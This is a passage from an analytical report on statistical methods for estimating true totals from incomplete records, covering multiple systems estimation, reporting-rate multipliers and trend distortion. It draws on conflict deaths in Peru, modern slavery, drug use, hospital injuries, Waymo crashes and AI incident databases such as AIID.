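By then there was a new list to test both figures against. A government ministry had collected its own register of victims, published in 2006, which included many killings by Shining Path. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), in *Reality and risk*, compared it with the earlier data and concluded that Rendon's estimate was impossible because it was lower than the number of killings already documented. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the overlap,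 after statistically assigning the records that named no perpetrator:

| Documented Shining Path killings | Number |
|---|---|
| In both the 2003 data and the new register | 4,340 |
| Only in the 2003 data | 6,294 |
| Only in the new register | 9,002 |
| Total | 19,636 |

In a rejoinder, Rendon wrote that the documented number before this assignment was 17,687, which is inside his interval and much closer to 18,341 than to 31,331. This defence is weak because a documented count is only a minimum for the total. Even if the total were 21,045, the top of the interval, only about 1,400 killings would be missing from every list, yet the new register alone had just added 9,002.

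Rendon's criticism of the subtraction is stronger. The subtraction often predicted negative numbers of killings for particular combinations of lists, and by Rendon's count only one of the 58 regional groups met the 2003 study's own standards. Manrique-Vallier and Ball, who had worked on that study, did not defend its results in their reply. They argued that Rendon's method was worse, partly because the nine regional groups were unrepresentative. Rendon answered that those groups contained 44% of the observed cases and covered five of the country's seven regions.

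The argument also depends on how well the records were matched. HRDAG calculated that Rendon's lowest figure, 15,089, would be possible only if the 2003 data and the new register shared at least 6,689 Shining Path victims. The analysts had found 4,091 before assigning perpetrators. They thought it unlikely that they had missed so many matches, because they had compared names, dates and places thoroughly enough to find 619 duplicates within the ministry's own register.

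The new register raised the number of documented victims to 34,962, confirming that the 2003 lists had missed at least 13,000 people. It didn't settle the overall total, because the new count is compatible with both 48,000 and 69,280.

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues then made new estimates from all seven lists. When they separated the victims only by perpetrator, they got 80,562 (67,470 to 111,808). After dividing the country into regions as well, they recommended 58,234 (56,741 to 61,289). Their second published estimate, 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387), used weaker starting assumptions about how likely a victim was to appear on each list. These last two intervals don't overlap, although they come from the same data. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) later estimated 69,970 (64,528 to 75,413) by assuming that the commission's list and the ombudsman's were conditionally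 independent. Most of these analyses put the total at roughly 58,000 to 70,000, but no single interval covers that range.

AI researchers could easily repeat the extrapolation that Rendon's critics objected to. Driverless-car crashes are among the best-documented AI incidents and therefore the easiest to estimate. If an analyst applied the reporting rate for these crashes to biased credit decisions, the estimated total would almost certainly be far too low, because lists overlap most on the kinds of incidents people already look for.

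Peru also shows the value of a list collected later and separately. If someone published an overlap estimate of AI incidents now, analysts could test it against a regulator's files in a few years. They would need individual records, but California plans to publish only a yearly summary.

### Modern slavery in the United Kingdom

In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery. He used 2013 data from the police, the National Crime Agency, local authorities, other government bodies, charities and similar organisations, and the public. Together these sources had identified 2,744 people. After the police and National Crime Agency lists were combined, only 221 of those people (8.1%) were on more than one list.

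No later survey or register has tested this estimate. In 2019 Whitehead and co-authors questioned whether such studies had sound assumptions, robust procedures and accurate results. The researchers behind the main slavery studies defended them. Binette and Steorts, who review the dispute in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, note that epidemiologists had a nearly identical argument two decades earlier.

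Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, also identified weaknesses in the estimate. A small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and other reasonable ways of choosing a model might select one of them. The results depended heavily on which links between lists a model included.

Binette and Steorts show that a small change in a program's settings can greatly change the estimate. The program adds a link between two lists only if the statistical evidence for it passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, the interval for the UK ran from 10,000 to 15,000 victims. At a very slightly smaller threshold, the lower end stayed at 10,000 but the upper end doubled to 30,000. There was no strong reason to prefer either threshold.

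They also tested the methods without new data. Local authorities had reported 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. The researchers hid the other 54 and checked whether they could recover the total of 94 from the overlaps among the remaining lists. They ran 11 such tests with data from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, and compared four methods.

The 95% intervals contained the true number in 60% to 90% of cases, depending on the method. Excluding one test with no overlap, the estimates were on average about 16% too low with the best method and 41% too low with the worst. The lower ends of the intervals were almost always below the true number. A simple model that treated the lists as independent did about as well as the complicated ones.

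These results are encouraging, but everybody in the tests had already come to some organisation's attention. Victims unknown to any organisation may be much harder to find. Binette and Steorts calculated what happens if some people are more likely to be listed than others. In one scenario, each list includes about 9% of victims on average, but individual chances vary widely (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points), and the estimate is about half the true total. Using three lists instead of two reduces the error considerably, but adding a fourth, fifth or sixth makes little difference.

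Analysts could run the same kind of test on AI incidents once the records in the three main trackers are properly matched. They would take only the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), use the overlap between the other two trackers to estimate how many there are, and compare the estimate with the actual count. An inaccurate estimate would be a strong reason not to use the method on these trackers, but an accurate one would be weaker evidence for the method, because the test can't include incidents that no journalist covered.

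### Drug users who were sent from one list to another

Health researchers often combine registers from services that refer people to each other. The main example in *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) is an attempt to count users of opiates and crack cocaine in England in 2009–10. The three lists covered people in drug treatment, arrested for possession or on probation. Together they contained 192,551 people, 14% of whom were on more than one list.

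Courts can put people arrested for possession on probation, and both the police and the probation service refer people to treatment. Someone who reaches a second list this way hasn't been found twice independently. Jones and colleagues compare this overlap to netting some fish, setting a few aside and adding them to the next catch.

Four models that fitted the drug data perfectly estimated about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000 drug users, and none of their 95% intervals overlapped. The usual rule for choosing between models, which leaves out the three-way term, selects 927,000 (840,700 to 1,024,800). That is more than three times the published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible given surveys and drug-related deaths. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, produced an even less plausible best-fitting estimate of 1,614,000.

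The two highest estimates differ because they use different odds ratios between the treatment and arrest lists for people not on probation. Among people on probation, the ratio was about 3.5. The standard model assumes the same ratio for everyone else, which implies 734,500 unseen drug users. If the two lists are instead independent among people not on probation, the number unseen falls to 211,500 and the total to 404,000.

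To test how referrals distort an estimate, Jones and colleagues created artificial populations of 200,000 people. In one, the three lists were independent except that the first two referred people to the third. Because people could reach the third list through either of the others, those on it who were also on the first list were less likely to be on the second, although the first two lists were unrelated in the population as a whole. The standard model assumed that the same pattern held outside the third list and estimated 173,800 people (170,300 to 177,600).

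In a second population, with some additional links between lists, the standard estimate was 306,500 (296,700 to 317,000). Referrals can therefore make a total too high or too low, and even the lower end of an interval may exceed the true total. A model that correctly described the referrals gave 199,800, but the researchers knew the right structure only because they had created the population.

The same problem probably affects some disease registers. One study of tuberculosis in England combined official notifications, laboratory reports and hospital records, although its authors noted that the people responsible for these sources worked closely together. Jones and colleagues don't show how much this changed the tuberculosis estimate. They advise researchers to choose sources that don't refer cases to each other. If that isn't possible, they advise recording where each referral came from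 and when each person joined each list, so that an analyst can remove likely referrals.

AI trackers could follow that advice with fairly little effort. AIID already records who submitted many of its reports. Indirect referrals are harder to trace, such as when a journalist finds a story in one tracker and writes an article that leads another tracker to add it. If every tracker published when and from what source its staff first learned of each incident, analysts could at least identify some of these cases.

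### Which features AI incident lists share

| | Gaza | Peru | UK slavery | English drug users | Main AI trackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can analysts match individual cases? | Yes | Yes, mainly by name | Yes | Yes | Often difficult |
| Do cases reach the lists separately? | Partly | Partly | Uncertain | No, because of referrals | Rarely, because of shared news sources |
| Number of original lists | 3 | 6, later 7 | 6 | 3, or 4 with prisons | 3 |
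| Outside evidence on the total | Household survey | Later register (a minimum only) | None | Surveys and deaths | None for incidents as a whole |

A good estimate needs identifiable victims and several lists, but the drug-use study had both and still produced an absurd total. Collecting the lists separately seems to matter more. Among the cases with a usable check, Gaza's lists came closest to this, and Peru's estimates became more credible once a new register had filled the largest gap in the old ones. Four cases can't establish a general rule, though, and only Gaza's estimate has been checked against an independent measurement of the same kind of total.

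AI incident researchers have enough lists, but the lists mostly lack the other features. Some narrower categories are more promising, such as court filings in which a lawyer cites cases that a chatbot invented. Each of these incidents has a case name, a court and usually a number, so matching would be almost as reliable as it was for named victims in Peru. An analyst would still need lists compiled separately, such as one from court records and another from complaints to bar associations, and would need to know which complaints began with a judge's referral.

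## Scaling up from an estimated reporting rate

An analyst with only one list of incidents can't look for overlaps. The true total is still within reach if another study shows what share of incidents ends up on that list:

true total = valid count / reporting rate

If 300 valid reports represent 10% of incidents, there were 3,000 incidents. The multiplier here is 10, which is one divided by the reporting rate.

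The analyst has to clean the count first, because the multiplier scales up errors along with incidents. At an assumed reporting rate of 5%, the 77 raw entries on chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor would give 1,540 cases, but the three cases left after cleaning would give 60.

### Why a small rate gives a wide range

Suppose a regulator has 300 valid reports and believes the reporting rate is between 3% and 15%. The true total is then between 300 / 0.15 = 2,000 and 300 / 0.03 = 10,000. Chance variation in the number of reports would change the estimate by only about 11% either way, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the fivefold range in the reporting rate.

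An error of one percentage point in the reporting rate has little effect on the estimated total when the rate is high, but a large effect when it is low. If the regulator assumes 50% and the true rate is 49%, the estimate is 600 when it should be 612. If the regulator assumes 3% and the true rate is 2%, the estimate is 10,000 when it should be 15,000.

A Bayesian model carries this uncertainty into the result by replacing the single rate with a probability distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is. A computer draws a rate from the distribution, divides the count by it and repeats this thousands of times. If every rate from 3% to 15% is equally likely, the median total is about 3,300, and there is a five-in-six chance that the total is below 6,000, the midpoint of the range. If the analyst instead treats equal percentage changes in the rate as equally likely, the median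 is about 4,500, a third higher, and no data supports one choice over the other.

Evidence about the reporting rate narrows the range of likely totals. Suppose the regulator interviews 100 randomly chosen victims and finds that eight had reported their incidents. If the model starts with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the 95% interval for the rate becomes 4.2% to 15.1%, and the total is probably between 2,000 and 7,200. If 80 out of 1,000 victims had reported, the total would be between about 3,000 and 4,600.

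Mengesha and colleagues use a similar approach for AI incidents. The analyst gives each quantity a median and an "uncertainty factor", and the 95% interval runs from the median divided by that factor to the median multiplied by it. A median of 4,500 with a factor of 2.2 roughly reproduces the regulator's original range. They advise giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

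### Asking victims whether they reported

The most direct way to learn a reporting rate is to survey people and ask the victims whom they told. Anderson (2021) did this in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, using surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints. Less than 1% had complained to a state or federal authority.

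The multiplier for the same frauds is therefore about 2 for complaints to anyone, 21 for complaints to agencies and Better Business Bureaus, and over 100 for complaints to state and federal authorities. It also depends on the type of fraud. Around 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to an agency or Bureau, but less than 1% of those who bought fraudulent weight-loss products did. If agencies and Bureaus received 100 complaints about each type, those complaints would represent about 500 debt-relief frauds and more than 10,000 weight-loss frauds. Applying the average rate of 4.8% to both would give about 2,080 of each.

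Complaint rates hardly changed across the three surveys, which suggests that a rate can stay usable for years if the types of fraud stay the same. But a survey can't find victims who never realised they had been cheated. Those people don't complain either, so the measured rate is too high, which makes the estimated total too low.

### Checking records for events nobody reported

Reviewing records can reveal harm that the victim didn't notice. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed the charts of 795 randomly selected patients from three US hospitals. Trained reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, then checked whether treatment had injured the patient. A physician had to approve each finding.

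The trigger method found 354 injuries, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. Four out of 393 is a reporting rate of 1%, or a multiplier of about 98. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from roughly 40 to 360. Neglect is unlikely to explain the low reporting rate, because the researchers had chosen hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The multiplier may even be too low, because chart reviews miss injuries that nobody recorded.

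Other hospitals had quite different rates. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl, 2014) used the same tool and found that staff had voluntarily reported 6% of injuries, which gives a multiplier of about 17.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice checked whether hospitals captured injuries found in national samples of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the injuries to patients discharged in October 2008. Ten years later, hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 injuries they answered questions about, or 35%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).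 They had missed 49%, and the other 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The multiplier for estimating all injuries from captured ones therefore fell from about 7 to between 2 and 3. Some of that fall may come from a broader measure, because the later study also counted injuries that hospitals had captured in other surveillance systems.

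The later study also shows how a disagreement over definitions can look like underreporting. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals often used narrow definitions. An AI reporting rate has to use the same definition as the count it corrects. For example, a rate that treats near misses as incidents would be wrong for a list that excludes them.

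An AI company could adapt the trigger method to its chat logs. Software could pick out conversations in which, for example, a user mentions going to hospital after following the chatbot's advice. Clinicians would then read those conversations, and the company could check how many of the harmed users had complained.

### Using the offender's own records

Police sometimes obtain a criminal group's own records of its victims, which don't depend on the victims' memory or honesty. In July 2022 the FBI gained secret access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware group that locked organisations' computers and demanded payment to unlock them. The U.S. Department of Justice said Hive had targeted more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries. FBI director Christopher Wray said at the January 2023 press conference announcing Hive's shutdown that only about 20% of its victims over the previous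 seven months had reported potential issues to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

That rate gives a multiplier of five, but Wray gave it as a round number without the underlying counts. He also didn't say whether it included victims who had reported only to police in another country. Most of the victims were US schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Such organisations know when ransomware has locked their computers, but someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money may not know that AI was involved.

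The same approach could work for AI-assisted fraud. If police seized the servers of a scam group that used voice-changing software, they could compare its list of victims with the complaints they had already received. The resulting reporting rate would apply most directly to that group's victims.

### Multiplying a chain of rates

Researchers who can't measure an overall reporting rate directly can estimate the share of events that pass each step towards a report. US food-poisoning figures rely on this method. A sick person normally enters the count of confirmed cases only after seeing a doctor and giving a stool sample, and only if the laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it. The 2011 edition of *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* used survey data for the first two steps. Among people with non-bloody diarrhoea, 18% saw a doctor, and 19% of those gave a sample. About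 3.4% therefore did both, which gives a multiplier of 29 before accounting for cases that laboratories miss. For people with bloody diarrhoea, the shares were 35% and 36%, which gives a multiplier of about 8.

The latest estimates come from Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*. Their calculation for the bacterium *Campylobacter* runs roughly as follows:

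| Step | Adjustment | Illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed cases | – | 72,218 |
| Add undiagnosed cases | × 52.8 | 3.81 million |
| Remove infections from foreign travel | 19% of cases | 3.09 million |
| Keep infections that came from food | 57% of cases | 1.76 million |

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations, drawing a new value for each uncertain input every time. Their published average was 1.87 million illnesses, with a 90% credible interval from 696,000 to 3.76 million. (A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.)

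The interval for another bacterium, *Clostridium perfringens*, was much wider. The researchers started with only 811 laboratory-confirmed cases. They multiplied these by 28.9 to account for cases missing from outbreak reports, then by 38.1 for undiagnosed cases, a multiplier they had to borrow from *Salmonella*. The estimate was 889,000 illnesses, with an interval from 19,300 to 3.09 million, a 160-fold range. An Australian study that used a similar method, *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, warns that giving only a point estimate can make the result look more certain than it is.

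A chain for AI voice-clone fraud would probably be even less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of victims realise it was fraud, 50% of those suspect AI, 5% of those tell an authority, and 1% of those cases reach the press. The press covers 0.015% of cases, so the multiplier is about 6,700. If each of the four shares could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the multiplier could easily be off by a factor of four. If all four errors go the same way, it could be off by a factor of 16.

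### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Underreporting matters more for robotaxis than for most AI systems because it can change whether they appear safer than human drivers. Under the federal crash-reporting order, companies had to report even trivial contacts until the rules changed in June 2025. Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes, or around a third of those with injuries, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

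Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 455 driverless Waymo incidents in the federal data for those years, or about 9.1 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. These figures allow several comparisons:

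| What is compared | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported Waymo incidents against police-reported human crashes | 9.1 | 4.06 | 124% higher |
| The same, doubling the human figure for unreported crashes | 9.1 | 8.1 | 12% higher |
| Only Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

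The first comparison is unfair to Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argued against comparing the company's incidents with police statistics because Waymo's data included contacts at less than 2 mph and pedestrians walking into stationary cars. Doubling the human figure makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully correct it, because the added crashes are ones that drivers would recognise as crashes, while Waymo's figure of 9.1 still includes many contacts that hardly anyone would call a crash.

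Waymo's researchers have used a more careful version of this correction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that adjusted for underreporting, vehicle type and road type. The study found that Waymo's vehicles had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers did.

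*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 68% figure, calls this approach reasonable but questions one assumption. The approach assumes that crashes drivers admit to in surveys but never reported to the police are similar to the minor incidents that robotaxi companies have to report. Comparing only serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deployed, largely avoids the problem but leaves far fewer crashes to study.

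Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi data. They used the company's description of each incident to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They classified 22% of 736 robotaxi crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

This method corrects for both the lower reporting threshold and drivers' underreporting. Anyone who also doubled the human count would correct for underreporting twice and wrongly conclude that Waymo's rate was 84% lower.

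The result's weakness is that it depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but they would have had to misjudge many crashes to reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. By Jang's count of 455 crashes, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139, more than a third of those they left out, for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate.

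Jang tested a version of the same standard with a language model, which classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate. However, adding or removing irrelevant details changed the model's answer in about 18% of test cases.

In Jang's comparison, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the IIHS researchers had judged not reportable. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would cut its advantage from 68% to about 38%. That correction is probably too large, because police may attend a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore if a person had been driving, and they don't necessarily file a report.

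Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles, and only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, but there was little data. Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. If San Francisco's drivers report fewer of their crashes, the measured human rate there is too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. Waymo may also do worse on San Francisco's streets, and police data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

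Comparisons that don't rely on police reports also favour Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used crash data from human Uber drivers in San Francisco and found a lower crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars, but a much higher rate for those of Cruise, its rival at the time. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. These were liability claims, which favour a company whose cars rarely hit someone else, so the reduction in all crashes could be smaller. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in these places and years, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

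### Why a borrowed rate may not fit

Reporting rates can vary widely even within one field, which makes it risky to take a rate from a better-studied field and apply it to AI. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared routine reports of side effects from medicines with the results of intensive monitoring. The median share that went unreported was 94%, which gives a multiplier of about 17. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or multipliers of about 6 to 50. An analyst with 300 reports could therefore estimate anywhere from about 1,700 to 15,000 side effects, depending on which study in that middle half they used.

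Serious harm isn't always reported much more often than other harm. In general practice, the median share of serious drug reactions that went unreported was 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. In most of the hospital studies, the share for serious reactions was still 95%. An analyst therefore can't assume that a tracker catches most severe AI incidents just because they are severe.

Reporting rates also differ between countries. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* gives a multiplier of 47 for *Campylobacter* infections in the European Union as a whole but 40,000 for Bulgaria, although such figures are very uncertain. Applying a United States reporting rate for AI harms to a country with few technology reporters could be just as misleading as applying the EU multiplier to Bulgaria.

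A reporting rate can also become outdated. The US multiplier for *Campylobacter* rose from 30.3 in the 2011 edition to 52.8 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers changed how they adjusted for people who don't see a doctor. The threshold for reporting a robotaxi crash rose in June 2025, so the finding that people would have reported 22% of crashes doesn't apply to newer data.

Some published multipliers for AI incidents aren't based on any measurement. *Incident Database Integration*, an online guide to estimating the risks of delegating work to AI, suggests that databases capture about 10% of incidents and recommends multiplying counts by 5 to 20. It also gives reporting rates by sector, such as 20–40% for healthcare and 1–5% for companies' internal tools, but cites no study for any of them. Its example code represents the 10% rate with a distribution about as narrow as one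 based on interviews with 100 victims, ten of whom had reported. Readers could mistake the resulting interval for evidence, although its width is based entirely on a guess.

Reporting rates borrowed from other fields will often be too high for AI. Fraud victims can usually tell researchers that they lost money, and ransomware victims know that somebody attacked them, but a loan applicant turned down by a biased credit model may never find out about the bias. Applying the 4.8% complaint rate for fraud to such cases would probably produce a much too low estimate of the number of incidents.

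### Asking about AI harm directly

A survey could measure a reporting rate for AI harm much as the fraud surveys did for fraud. The rates from those surveys are too old to use for AI harm, because the last survey dates from 2017, before voice cloning was cheap and chatbots were widely used. The 1.3% disclosure rate from companies' securities filings isn't a substitute either, because it covers only incidents that were already public.

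Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys of scam exposure to estimate how many people face voice-clone fraud. Researchers could use the same kind of survey to ask victims what happened, why they think AI was involved, and whether they told their bank, the police, a regulator or a journalist. They should ask about each recipient separately because each list of incidents needs its own reporting rate. They should also ask for any evidence of AI use, since a victim may mistake a human impersonator for a cloned voice.

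The survey would have to be large. If 1% of adults had experienced such a fraud and 5% of those had told the police, a survey of 10,000 people would find about 100 victims, five of whom had reported the fraud. The 95% interval for the reporting rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 9 to 61. Researchers could narrow that range more cheaply by interviewing a random sample of victims from a bank's fraud records, but the result would leave out people who had never told their bank.

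Surveying companies is less promising, because a company that hid an incident from a regulator may also hide it from a researcher. The hospital studies offer a better model, because the inspector general's reviewers identified the injuries themselves before asking each hospital what it had recorded. Of the 94 injuries that hospitals had recorded, they were required to report 15 externally and had reported five of those 15. An auditor with access to an AI company's logs could likewise draw a random sample, identify the reportable failures and check which ones the company had reported to the authorities.

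## How reporting changes distort the trend

To estimate how many AI incidents happened in a year, an analyst needs the reporting rate, which is the share of incidents that were reported. Comparing two years requires the rate for each, and nobody has measured it for AI incidents as a whole in any year. Anyone who takes a rising count to mean rising harm is assuming, usually without saying so, that the rate stayed the same.

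### The growth rule

Once an analyst has removed false entries and duplicates, each year's count equals the true total multiplied by that year's reporting rate. Dividing the second year by the first gives:

growth in count = growth in true total × growth in reporting rate

Growth here is a factor, so 1.10 means a rise of 10%. An invented case shows how far apart the terms can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
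|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 10,000 | 11,000 | +10% |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 3% | +50% |
| Count | 200 | 330 | +65% |
| Count × 50 | 10,000 | 16,500 | +65% |

The count grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.50 = 1.65, although harm rose by only 10%. Scaling up the counts with a fixed multiplier can't correct the trend, because it scales both years equally. A multiplier of 50 gives the correct total for year 1, but in year 2 it gives 16,500 when the true figure is 11,000. The right multiplier for year 2 is about 33.

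Changes in reporting can even make the incident count rise when harm is falling, or fall when harm is rising. If harm falls by 20% while the reporting rate doubles, the count rises by 60%. If harm grows by 50% while reporters lose interest and the reporting rate halves, the count falls by 25%.

Trends, like totals, are most easily distorted when the reporting rate is low. Raising the rate by one percentage point adds 50% to the count if the rate started at 2%, but only 2% if it started at 50%.

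### What the AI Index series can support

The most widely quoted trend comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It takes its yearly totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The rise from 2023, when there were 149, to 2024 was almost the same, at 56%. What the latest rise implies about harm depends on what happened to the reporting rate:

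| Assumed change in the reporting rate, 2024 to 2025 | Implied change in true incidents |
|---|---|
| Fell by 25% | +107% |
| No change | +55% |
| Rose by 25% | +24% |
| Rose by 55% | None |
| Doubled | −22% |

If AIID captured 1% of incidents in 2024, a rise in that share to 1.55% would explain the whole increase in recorded incidents. Existing data can't rule out such a small shift. Atherton, an AIID editor, said that increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

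*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, notes that documented incidents have more than doubled since 2023. It treats this increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing the capacity to make AI safe, and calls the counts severe underestimates. They probably are, but this means only that the level of harm is higher than the counts suggest and doesn't establish that harm is rising.

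AIID also revises its totals for past years, as Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series, both warn. The newest year is usually the least complete because editors have had the least time to find its incidents. Suppose AIID will eventually list 400 incidents for each of two years but has found only 300 for the second so far. A chart drawn now would show a 25% fall instead of a flat trend.

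The fix is to count each year's incidents after the same delay, such as three months after the year ends. The 2026 edition reports 233 incidents for 2024, the same number as the 2025 edition, so it probably compares two early counts. That is fairer than comparing an early count for 2025 with a fully updated one for 2024, but it still requires editors to have worked equally quickly in both years.

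There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. AIID held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and its highest incident number had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Editors added roughly 600 incidents in those 13 months, or about 46 a month, while incidents dated to 2025 averaged 30 a month. The two rates aren't comparable because the additions include older events, such as the 2021 arrest in Maryland. Counting every addition as a new event would suggest an acceleration that may come entirely from work on the backlog.

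Stanford HAI notes that the OECD's monitor, AIM, also shows a sharp increase. This is weak confirmation, because closer press attention to AI would raise both counts.

### Six reasons a count can rise

A higher count can come from at least six changes, which call for different evidence:

| Cause | What changes | Evidence that could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Exposure | Miles driven, users or conversations |
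| More harm per use | Base rate | Checks on a random sample of uses |
| More press coverage | Reporting rate | Repeated surveys that ask victims who heard about their case |
| More contributors or wider searches | Reporting rate | Submission records, or a count from a fixed set of sources |
| New reporting rules | Reporting rate | The date a rule took effect, and a comparison group it didn't cover |
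| Late entries | Completeness of recent years | Copies of the database saved at the same age |

The trackers' own records can help with the last three. AIID records who submitted many of its reports, so an analyst could recount only the incidents submitted by contributors active in both years. The Kosovo search described earlier would then no longer look like a surge in incidents. Analysts can also check when a new law took effect and use old copies of the database to count the entries that arrived late.

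A rise in the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) could come from more use of AI, more harm per use or more news coverage, and the database's records can't be used to tell which. If chatbots injured twice as many people, or newspapers reported twice the share of injuries, AIID would receive the same number of additional articles. Counting only articles from a fixed set of newspapers wouldn't rule out more coverage, because those newspapers may have hired more technology reporters.

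The public-health study tries to separate changes in harm from changes in reporting by adding outside data. Its model combines AIID's incidents with measures of use, an adjustment for reporting delays, and Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a topic. If incidents and searches rise together, the model can attribute some of the rise to attention. But a real wave of voice-clone scams would also lead more people to search for voice cloning, so adjusting for searches could remove part of the increase the analyst wants to detect.

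In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's count rose by 55%. Among the affected businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remainder, which presumably had more than five or didn't know, fell from 28% to 21%. These answers don't show a clear rise or fall in incidents. The survey also left out China, and it measures what companies noticed in their own operations rather than what happened to the public.

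### Shares of media coverage

One way to avoid distortion from growing attention is to study shares instead of totals. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares increased, some declined and others rose only intermittently.

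If newspapers doubled their coverage of every kind of AI harm, the incident count for each theme would double, but its share of the total would stay the same. A general increase in AI news therefore can't explain why a theme's share is growing.

A theme's share of entries depends on its harm and reporting rate relative to other themes', so deepfakes can gain share because there are more of them or because editors find them more interesting. A falling share doesn't imply falling harm. If privacy accounts for 50 of 500 entries one year and 80 of 1,000 the next, its share drops from 10% to 8% while its count rises by 60%. If all harms double together, the shares stay the same.

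Reporting changes can also distort counts by type of harm. Booth reports that AIID's incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while those involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. Scams may well have grown that fast, but the fall in discrimination cases is weak evidence of a real decline, because a biased credit model is no easier to notice than before and reporters busy with deepfakes have less time to look for one.

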